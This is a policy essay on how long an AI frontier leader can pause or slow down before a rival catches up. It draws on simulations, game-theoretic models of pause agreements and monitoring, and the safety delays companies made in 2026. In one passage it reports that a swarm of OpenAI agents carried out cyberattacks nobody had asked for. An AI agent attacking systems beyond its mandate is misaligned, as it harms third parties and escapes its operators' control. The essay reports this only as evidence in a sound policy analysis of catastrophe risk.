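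A leader that slows down while rushing to improve security might have a larger lead when it matters most than one that races. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies cannot yet keep out state attackers, so if the United States races to superhuman AI, China could steal it right after it is built. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, likewise argues that the United States can't rely on its lead while a rival could steal most of it overnight.

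In the example, the leader stops for six months and its gap falls from 12 points to 3.6. If it has halved diffusion by the time it restarts at 2 points a month, the gap is back to 12 points within nine months and keeps growing towards 24. The leader would have done better still by improving its security without pausing, if that were possible. The argument for pausing therefore depends on the pause either making the security work happen or keeping the leader from building something especially dangerous that the follower could steal in the meantime.

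### What the leader gains from a pause

Gan also simulates the chance of a catastrophe, meaning loss of control of AI or a comparable failure. Using a model of a given ability carries some risk every month, and training a more capable one adds risk because nobody yet knows its properties. Gan ignores the follower at first and sets the total risk at 75 percent for a leader developing at full speed. Three quarters of this risk falls in the second half of the capability scale, which the leader covers in the last three months of an 18-month sprint.

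Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger at every later level. A year of this research at the leader's usual rate, using 5 percent of its compute, cuts later danger by nearly two thirds. Returns diminish here too, so a leader that halts and moves all its research compute into safety has 11 times as much compute for safety but learns only about 2.2 times as fast. A year at that rate still cuts later danger by nearly nine tenths.

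The table shows the simulated chance of catastrophe when a racing follower is included. The middle column assumes that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country reaches the top of the scale. The last column assumes that the danger continues until both countries reach it.

| Leader's policy | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
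| Pause for 12 months, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pause for 12 months, with all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| Keep advancing, but raise safety to 25% of compute at customers' expense | 57% | 99% |
| Limit research to 5% of compute throughout, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Keep risk under a monthly ceiling | 97% | 99% |

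Delay alone does little to lower the risk. A year's pause cuts it from 80 to 29 percent if the leader spends the year on safety, but only to 71 percent if the leader uses its chips to serve customers. Raising safety research to a quarter of all compute, without slowing down, lowers the risk more than a pause spent serving customers.

A longer lead makes a longer pause possible. If the leader halves diffusion before a safety pause, it can pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and the risk falls from 29 to 18 percent. About three fifths of that reduction comes from the extra months, and the rest comes from keeping the follower further behind.

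These gains depend heavily on what happens after the leader finishes. The middle column is right only if the winner also removes the danger from the other country's AI, for example by using its own AI for some kind of defensive intervention. Gan calls this an assumption, not a result of the model. It is a demanding assumption, because an intervention strong enough to make a rival's AI program safe might be hard to tell apart from the permanent dominance that rivals would have reason to fight.

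Without such an intervention, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, because the follower keeps going until it finishes and builds up safety knowledge at only half the leader's usual rate. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a pause falls to 47 percent. If the leader races instead of pausing, sharing lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, because the leader has had less time to learn something worth sharing.

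A leader in this position would want its safety methods to spread and its other methods to stay secret. This is difficult because the same research often contributes to both.

### Why some slowdowns raise the risk

The monthly risk ceiling gives the worst result in the table, although it sounds the most careful. The leader slows just enough to keep the danger it creates each month below a fixed level, and moves the compute it saves into safety. This would reduce the risk from 75 to 65 percent if no other country were developing AI, but with a racing follower it raises the risk from 80 to 97 percent.

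This happens because the leader slows down late. Its systems become most dangerous near the top of the scale, so a ceiling lets it move quickly at first and then holds it back for a long time at a high level of ability. The follower, which is copying the leader and has no ceiling, catches up at that level. Two countries then run highly capable and dangerous systems for many months, one of them with poor safety practices. The follower's contribution to the risk rises from 13 percentage points in a race to 47 under the ceiling.

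A rule that the leader may use only older models for AI research fails in the same way. It would cut the leader's risk to 68 percent if there were no follower, but it raises the combined risk to 87 percent. Limiting research to 5 percent of compute works better because it spreads the delay over the whole scale, and the leader spends most of the extra time at levels where neither country's systems are very dangerous.

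A leader can also go too slowly without losing first place. In the model, it can devote as little as 0.85 percent of its compute to research and still stay ahead until it finishes. But it then takes 47 months to finish, and if it uses a quarter of its compute for safety, the risk is 67 percent, nearly all of it from the follower.

The AI Futures Project recommends almost the opposite timing. It thinks delay is most valuable late in the process, when the risk of moving too fast is highest and capable AI systems can help with safety research and government. For that reason, it prefers a well-run limit on risk to a constant limit on research compute.

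Much of this disagreement depends on whether safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. In Gan's calibration, a month of safety research yields the same amount of knowledge at every level of ability, so a late month has no advantage over an early one. If AI systems near human level made safety research many times more productive, late delays would look better and the 97 percent would fall, perhaps by a lot. The AI Futures Project concedes that the leader may do better to spend its extra time at lower levels when rivals can easily steal or distill a model.

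The exact figure in the risk ceiling result therefore deserves little weight, but the mechanism behind it is a reason for caution. A rule that makes one developer safer can increase the total danger by letting a less careful developer catch up at the worst time.

### When both countries pause

A leader that pauses alone can do so for at most its catch-up time before it is overtaken. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same and the pause can last longer. In the simulation, a mutual pause for safety research leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasts 12 months, 7 percent if it lasts 24 and 2.3 percent if it lasts 36. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the danger continues until both finish, even the 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

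The difficulty is that either country could restart in secret. The leader then has to discover this and restart before the follower overtakes it. Gan calls the time available the response window. At the start of the pause it is the ordinary catch-up time of 12 months, but it shrinks as the pause continues:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Detection rate needed, per month | Worth its cost to both? |
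|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | No |

The catch-up time falls because both countries keep adding chips while their AI does not improve. After two years of doubling its compute every six months, the follower has 16 times as much, and its own research would run four times as fast as at the start. A secret program then needs 5.74 months to catch up. The leader has lost half of its response time, but the capability gap does not show this because neither country's test scores have changed.

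An inspection system that is fast enough at the start of a pause can become too slow later. Suppose inspectors need ten months to discover a secret program. If the follower started the program on the first day of the pause, inspectors would find it two months before the follower caught up. If the follower started it a year into the pause, inspectors would find it more than a month after the follower had taken the lead.

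Gan then calculates how much monitoring it would take to deter cheating. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a mutual pause, 3.2 for cheating successfully, 1.0 for a race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development and both get the race payoff. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent. The required monthly detection rate is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, divided by the response window in months, so halving the window doubles the required rate.

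Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will spend at most that much on monitoring. At the assumed cost of monitoring, this allows a detection rate of at most 5.6 percent a month, which is enough only while the response window is at least 6.9 months. The window falls below that in month 18.9, and from then on at least one country would do better to let the agreement lapse.

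The date is sensitive to the inputs:

- Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile through month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement not worth starting.
- If the leader needs two months to restart after a discovery, the date moves forward to month 10.9. It moves by the same amount if compute doubles every three months instead of six.
- If both countries also carry out and verify the same amount of safety research, the date moves back to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

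The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any of these cases supports. By Gan's reasoning, though, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so an agreement that stopped both countries from adding chips would keep the catch-up time at 12 months. New data centers are also easier to see than research, but both countries would have to give up compute they could have used for ordinary business.

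Agreements are harder between close rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the assumed cost, such an agreement could not start. A leader with more chips than its rival therefore has more time to pause, whether jointly or alone. But if the leader is too strong, the follower may have less interest in the agreement. If a race would give the leader 55 percent of the control at stake instead of half, the follower has more reason to cheat, and the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

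At the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating, a secret program still has a 68 percent chance of not being discovered in time. The agreement holds because the cheater would lose so much if it were caught in time. A government that found those odds alarming would have to pay for more monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner.

The payoffs are also based on a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, compared with 80 percent in the simulation. At 80 percent, joining a race would at first be so dangerous that the leader would prefer to stay paused even after discovering a secret program, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. After about six months of safety research, the risk would be low enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement would then be worthwhile only until month 10.4.

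Being overtaken may matter less than it does in the game. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the leader's frozen level after a year, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first if it restarts on schedule. Once the follower is ahead, it no longer has anyone to copy. Gan's response window is therefore the right measure only if a temporary lead is decisive, for instance if the follower could use it to attack.

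### How reliable is the 12-month figure?

Gan presents his results as an illustration, and the risk levels in particular are invented. The 75 percent figure is an example from the AI Futures Project, and the effect of safety research comes from that group's guess that strict regulation could lower the risk to 40 percent. Other reasonable inputs change the results substantially. For example, if the leader needs 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the risk is 49 percent instead of 29 percent even with the best possible pause.

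The follower also keeps racing along a fixed path whatever the leader does. Yet a halt by the leader might persuade China to slow down too, as the AI Futures Project hopes, or China might see it as a chance to get ahead. In the running example, a follower that doubled its research when the leader halted would catch up in about seven months instead of 11, while one that halved it would take nearly 16. That range of more than eight months is larger than the effect of any chip or security policy in Gan's comparison.

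Diffusion in the model runs only from leader to follower. *America First*, an essay on the dispute over Kimi K3, points out that American developers have adopted several techniques that Chinese developers pioneered. If the follower kept publishing its methods, a leader that slowed down could also learn from the follower's progress, which would make the leader harder to overtake than the formula implies.

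The speed of the follower's own research is the input most at odds with the evidence. To make a six-month lag fit with a 12-month catch-up time, Gan has to assume that, without copying, the follower's research would run at only 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same level of ability. Because speed rises with the square root of compute, the leader could match the follower's speed with 1.7 percent of its own compute. If compute were the only difference between the two countries, the leader would need about 58 times as much as the follower.

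Estimates of the compute that China can use are much less lopsided. Parrack puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1, and Sullivan's figure, which includes smuggling and remote access, was under 3 to 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even this low estimate is three times the model's figure, and it covers only chips that those companies own.

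Parrack estimates that an American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square-root rule. By that rule, a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute would do its own research a third as fast. In that case, Gan's results for followers that do more of their own research suggest that catching up would take between seven and a half and nine months, if the lag is still six months.

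The lower figure seems too low, although Chinese developers do use worse chips and software, and dozens of them share the country's compute. For their speed to be 13 percent of the leader's rather than a third, they would have to be about two and a half times less productive with the same compute. That is hard to believe of researchers whose techniques American companies adopt, so eight or nine months seems a better estimate than 12 of how long a leader six months ahead could stop.

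The same correction affects leaders that only slow down. With the original figure, the leader can be sure of keeping its lead if it uses 0.86 percent of its compute for research. With a 9-to-1 advantage, it would need about 5.6 percent, slightly more than the 5 percent used in the most successful gradual slowdown. A leader that used 5 percent might still finish first, but it could no longer be sure of staying ahead if the process took longer than expected.

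## Will a leader give up speed for safety?

A leader that could safely stop for eight or nine months may still decide not to stop at all. It would lose sales and some of its lead, while its rivals would share the benefit of a lower risk of disaster. Economists and philosophers have modelled when a leader would choose to delay under these conditions, and decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 give a rough idea of how much delay real leaders accept.

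### How much safety a lead can buy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

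Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. As in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a team gets 1 minus its enmity if a rival succeeds. Enmity measures how much the team minds losing.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to cut precautions and win. If the leader's safety is s, the follower has two options:

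- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth 0.5 to the follower, so the follower expects 0.5s.
- It can win by choosing a safety level just below s − 0.2, to make up for its lower capability. It then expects almost s − 0.2.

The follower holds back as long as 0.5s is at least s − 0.2, so s can be at most 0.4, and the leader chooses 0.4. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

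At that point the follower would be just as well off winning with a safety of 0.2 as losing. If it chooses 0.2, the final scores are equal, because the leader has used its whole advantage of 0.2 to be 0.2 safer. The leader's AI still has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster, but if the leader chose any more safety, it would lose the race to a less careful rival. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

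| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

With an enmity of 0.5, each extra 0.1 of lead raises the leader's safety by 0.2. Safety rises by more than the lead because the follower minds losing to a safer leader less, and so has less reason to gamble. But a policy that lengthens the lead may also increase enmity. If chip controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

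In this model the leader is entirely willing to give up its lead for safety, and only the risk that the follower will overtake it limits how much of it the leader gives up. A real company also wants the sales that come from being well ahead, so it will probably keep part of its lead.

### More competitors

A leader's margin tends to be smaller when more teams are racing, because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. Armstrong and colleagues derive a formula for the chance of disaster when teams know each other's capabilities. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5, the formula gives a 42 percent chance with two teams and 67 percent with five.

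Adding competitors can also lead firms to shift resources from safety to speed, even if nobody is ahead. Suppose several equal firms share an industry's chips, and each values only a safe AI of its own. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the chips the industry devotes to speed. If it wins, its chance of causing a disaster equals the share of its own chips that it devoted to speed.

If the industry's total number of chips is fixed and there are n firms, each firm does best by spending (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its budget on speed. That share is a third with two firms, 40 percent with three and 44 percent with five. A single firm could spend almost everything on safety.

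If a disaster at one firm would also ruin the others, crowding can keep firms racing even when each expects the technology to do it more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out could still be ruined by another firm's mistake.

Mergers, limits on chips and binding promises could each reduce this pressure. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A merger of the three leading American companies would remove the pressure they put on each other, but the merged company would still compete with dozens of Chinese developers and would have a great deal of power.

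### When two firms can pace themselves

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its level of safety once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to full speed. The level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, called the safety threshold, rises steadily but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed.

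There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes higher, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow with its distance above the threshold. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall, by a smaller amount, with its rival's. Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means advancing along the threshold.

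What happens depends on how the risk from racing compares with the extra profit. Suppose that racing instead of pacing would add 20 percentage points a year to each firm's profit growth if both did it, and 40 points to one firm's growth if its rival's speed stayed the same. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas there are then three cases:

- If racing carries less than about an 18 percent risk of disaster a year, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Either would do better by racing.
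- Between 18 and 33 percent, both racing and pacing are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above 33 percent, pacing is stable but mutual racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down at least briefly, even against a rival that always races.

These thresholds are high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Faster progress in safety research also encourages pacing, since firms then give up less growth by staying within the threshold.

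In the middle case, the leader can have no reason to slow down even though both firms would be better off pacing. In one of the paper's examples, the leader is exactly at the threshold and the follower is slightly behind. If the leader waits for the follower and both then pace, neither faces any risk. But if the follower would race regardless, waiting would earn the leader about 1.5 percent less than racing at once, so it races.

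When the firms pace, the leader gives up its entire lead. The follower goes at full speed until it draws level, and then both advance together. A leader far above the threshold never waits, because safety research would take too long to catch up, and meanwhile the leader would lose growth and stay exposed to disaster. Pacing therefore gets harder the longer both firms put it off.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

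Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay, such as the time between building a model and releasing it. Each firm promises to pace as long as the other does, and to race forever if it sees the other cheat. A firm that cheats can go at full speed until its rival notices. By then it has a lead that its rival cannot close, because neither can go faster than full speed.

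The next table uses the same profit figures as before. It assumes that the threshold rises at half of full speed, that the risk above it is constant, and that firms discount future profits at 50 percent a year.

| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Under 18% | Pacing fails with any delay |
| 20% | 4 months |
| 22% | 11 months |
| 26% | 2 years |
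| Over 33% | Any delay |

The exact numbers depend on those assumptions, but the general pattern is that a delay of a few months rules out pacing only if the firms think the risk is barely worth avoiding. A firm that takes the danger seriously can tolerate a fair amount of secrecy. Copying would also help, though the model leaves it out, because a rival could learn from the cheater's models once they appeared. A secret lead would then shrink over time, making cheating less worthwhile.

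Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, the risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, because the teams cannot find out that the race is close. The two results differ because Armstrong's teams cannot respond to what they learn. Developers release new models every few months and can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably fits them better.

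To shorten the delay, Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to reveal internal progress before release. They give the example of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI systems.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their safety commitments depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax those safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

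The last condition stops OpenAI from taking less care than a careless rival, as the follower threatens to do in Armstrong's model. But it still allows OpenAI to lower its standards towards those of the least careful developer.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Time magazine reported that the new version promised a delay only if the company's leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

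A good argument for such a clause is that, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable firm, so a follower that stops gives up profit without making anyone safer. The clause's weakness is that Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead. Estimates of a lead vary so much that a company unwilling to delay can usually find a reason to say the condition has not been met.

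### What delays have cost

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

The decision delayed OpenAI's next flagship by at most about six weeks. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 index points a year, the frontier advances by about 1.6 points in that time, a fifth of the gap between the best closed and open-weight models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second when it came out, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI may have missed a few weeks in first place, but there is no sign that it lost its position for longer.

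Shelving a finished model also sets a developer back less than slowing research does. OpenAI lost sales, but its researchers could keep working and use what they learned from GPT-6.1 in the next model. Meanwhile, Chinese developers could not copy a model that was not on sale. The decision may therefore have shortened OpenAI's lead over other American companies, or put it further behind them, while slightly lengthening the American lead over China.

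*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a different kind of delay, in which Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the delay was mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

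If Anthropic was three months ahead of the next American company, a six-week delay would equal half its lead. Anthropic would probably lose less than that, because it can do other research while it waits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says that Anthropic moved the start from November to January, and that the company will postpone it again if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

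Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

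The 14-day wait slows Anthropic only a little at present, by at most about a week per model. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Even without that help, the company would therefore make about as much progress in 14 days as it now makes in a week, and it can still use its older models. The delay would approach two weeks if new models came to do nearly all the research.

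Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. By the same calculation, six waits of 14 days would delay that level by six to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by six to 18 months. Häggström is right that the current promise gains very little time, but the longer wait Amodei recommends would be a serious delay.

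These decisions are partly consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a higher risk from racing makes pacing easier to sustain. They came after a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including attacks connected with the company Hugging Face. The incident gave developers reason to think that racing was riskier than they had believed. But the companies also had reason to fear regulation and bad publicity, so the decisions are weak evidence for the model.

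### How much time the 2026 proposals need

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by the AI Futures Project). Such an effort would not depend on the size of the American lead.

A week later the AI Futures Project proposed ways for the United States to begin alone. It relies on the same catch-up time of about a year that Gan adopted. If China seemed about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again. The proposal has four options, and Gan's simulations tested a version of each:

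- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers, with any surplus left idle.
- **Fixed shares of compute.** At least 70 percent would go to customers and 25 percent to safety research. Companies would publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions.
- **Older models for research.** Companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
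- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe a month.

The publication rule in the second option is useful because regulators can't easily tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. If a company has to publish the results, it gains little by passing off capabilities work as safety research, since its competitors would get the benefit without paying for the compute.

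The group is confident that strict pacing should start by the time a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether to start sooner.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

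Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on alignment. That is several times the lead he thinks any American company has over the next one. It is also longer than the eight or nine months the United States could probably pause before China caught up. His plan therefore needs its second and third steps, although he says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

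In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that even two years would be too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail.

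| Proposal or policy | Delay | What makes the delay possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | Up to 2 weeks a model | A lead of a few months over American rivals |
| AI Futures Project's domestic plan | Up to about a year | A lag of 4–8 months and a catch-up time of about a year |
| Amodei's September plan | An extra year or two | Coordination between companies, then countries |
| Lifland's preferred course | Many years | An agreement with China |

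American policy so far leaves most of this to the companies. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the terms of a White House meeting that September were that technology leaders would press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the resulting accord did support steps similar to embedded evaluators. He also proposed a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and pacing.

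### Will rivals wait?

The most common objection to these plans is that a rival would use the time to catch up. Leavy (2026) makes it in the title of his article, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection is weak against a six-week delay but strong against one long enough for the rival to catch up. Even a short delay narrows the gap, though, so several close together can add up to a serious loss.

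Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If three American companies split the American compute equally, each would have only three times as much as a single Chinese project. Each would still be ahead, but would have much less room to slow down than a single American project with all of that compute.

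The harm from losing the lead also depends on what the lead would achieve. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If it would not, a leader could risk a brief period in second place, whereas a leader that expects AI to decide everything will take almost any other risk to avoid falling behind.

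American companies may be easier to persuade than China. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX all voiced support for pacing after Amodei's September essay. But they give up nothing until a rule binds them, and each could sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to go first.

Critics also suspect the motives of a leader that asks everyone to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A rule that slowed every company equally would tend to keep the current leader in front. That is a reason for governments and outside evaluators to set the pace, but it does not show that the current pace is safe.

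### Would the time be useful?

A pause does little good if nobody knows how to use it. Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when some researchers called for a pause. The models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from today's models about how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

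The first results support him more clearly on security than on alignment. During its delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but extra weeks reliably help with fixing known kinds of flaws. Alignment may need new ideas, which can take years, and Lifland doubts that developers will solve it within a year or two, even with AI's help.

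Companies could also use a pause to prepare for a burst of progress afterwards. The AI Futures Project warns that they might generate training data to use later, and that their engineers would keep making AI cheaper to run. A six-month pause could then delay dangerous AI by much less than six months. Requiring companies to spend part of their compute on published safety research would make such preparation harder, because they would have to produce useful safety work during the pause.

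### Is the lead ever large enough?

A leader that intends to slow down once it is far enough ahead may never think it has reached that point. It can say that waiting is too risky while the gap is narrow, and if the gap widens, it can say that its rival is catching up, or that dangerous AI is close and the lead will soon matter more. Because estimates of the lead are uncertain, it can also choose the one that suits its purpose, such as three months when it wants to race or ten months when it wants to reassure the public.

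Amodei wants Anthropic to lead because other companies copy the leader's safety practices, for instance to compete for staff, but he accepts that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic could set an example from second or joint first place. Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, though less powerfully than leading. If so, a few months out of first place would reduce Anthropic's influence and remove much of its commercial advantage, but Anthropic could still get other companies to copy its safety practices, which is its stated reason for wanting to lead.

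In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each accepted a delay of several weeks without waiting for a comfortable lead, which is better than this objection predicts. But both delays were shorter than the few months that separate American companies, and Anthropic rejected the longer wait its own chief executive recommended. Neither company has done anything to suggest that it would delay for a year on its own, even with a year's lead.

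## What goes wrong when a decision treats the lead as fixed?

A government might reason that it should race because racing is better whether its lead is short or long. This argument can fail if racing changes the lead. Decision theorists found the same mistake decades ago in arguments about nuclear weapons.

### Acts, states and outcomes

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician L. J. Savage set out the standard way to describe a choice. The decision-maker lists the available acts in the rows of a table and the possible states of the world in the columns. Each cell gives the outcome of one act in one state and a number for how good that outcome is.

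Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 0 in the rain and −1 on a dry day, because it is a nuisance. Leaving it at home is worth −10 in the rain and 0 on a dry day. Savage's rule is to weight the value of each outcome by the probability of its state and choose the act with the highest average. If the chance of rain is 30 percent, carrying the umbrella averages −0.7 and leaving it averages −3, so carrying it is better.

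When one act is better than another in every state, decision theorists say that the better act dominates. Choosing it without considering probabilities is safe only if the states do not depend on the act, as Savage required. The decision to carry an umbrella meets this requirement because carrying one does not affect the weather.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who treats his exam result as fixed. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass.

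The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used a more serious example in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). A nation is deciding whether to have nuclear weapons, and it knows that its rival will do whatever it does. In Titelbaum's version, the outcomes have these values:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Suppose war scores −100 if both sides have nuclear weapons and −50 if neither does. Peace scores 0 with the weapons, because they can cause accidents, and 50 without them. Disarming is then 50 points better whether or not war comes. But someone who believes in deterrence will say that arming makes war less likely. If the chance of war is 10 percent when both sides arm and 80 percent when both disarm, arming averages −10 and disarming averages −30.

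The argument for disarming needs the extra premise that the chance of war is the same whichever act the nation chooses. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post about the book, quotes this premise from Jeffrey. An advocate of disarmament could defend it by arguing that nuclear weapons cause as many wars by accident as they deter. The premise doesn't have to be exactly true, because with these values, arming is better only if it lowers the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points.

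There are two ways to repair a table whose states depend on the acts. Savage's is to describe the states differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a smoker considering quitting. Her lifespan is a bad choice of state because smoking affects it. A better choice is how her body would respond to smoking, which does not depend on whether she quits. The next section repairs strategy maps in a similar way, by describing what the lead would be under each available choice.

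Jeffrey keeps the original states but uses a separate set of probabilities for each act, as in the deterrence calculation. This method is simpler, and it is enough to show what goes wrong with treating the lead as fixed.

### A race-or-pace example

A government can treat today's lead as fixed, because nothing it does now can change it. But the lead matters most when AI becomes dangerous, which may be years away, and the government's choice can affect how large the lead is by then. Strategy maps make it easy to confuse today's lead with the later one, because planners look up today's lead and choose a strategy that will take years to carry out.

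The numbers in the following example are invented. A short lead means the follower's catch-up time will be six months when AI becomes dangerous, and a long lead means it will be 12 months. The table gives the chance of a good outcome.

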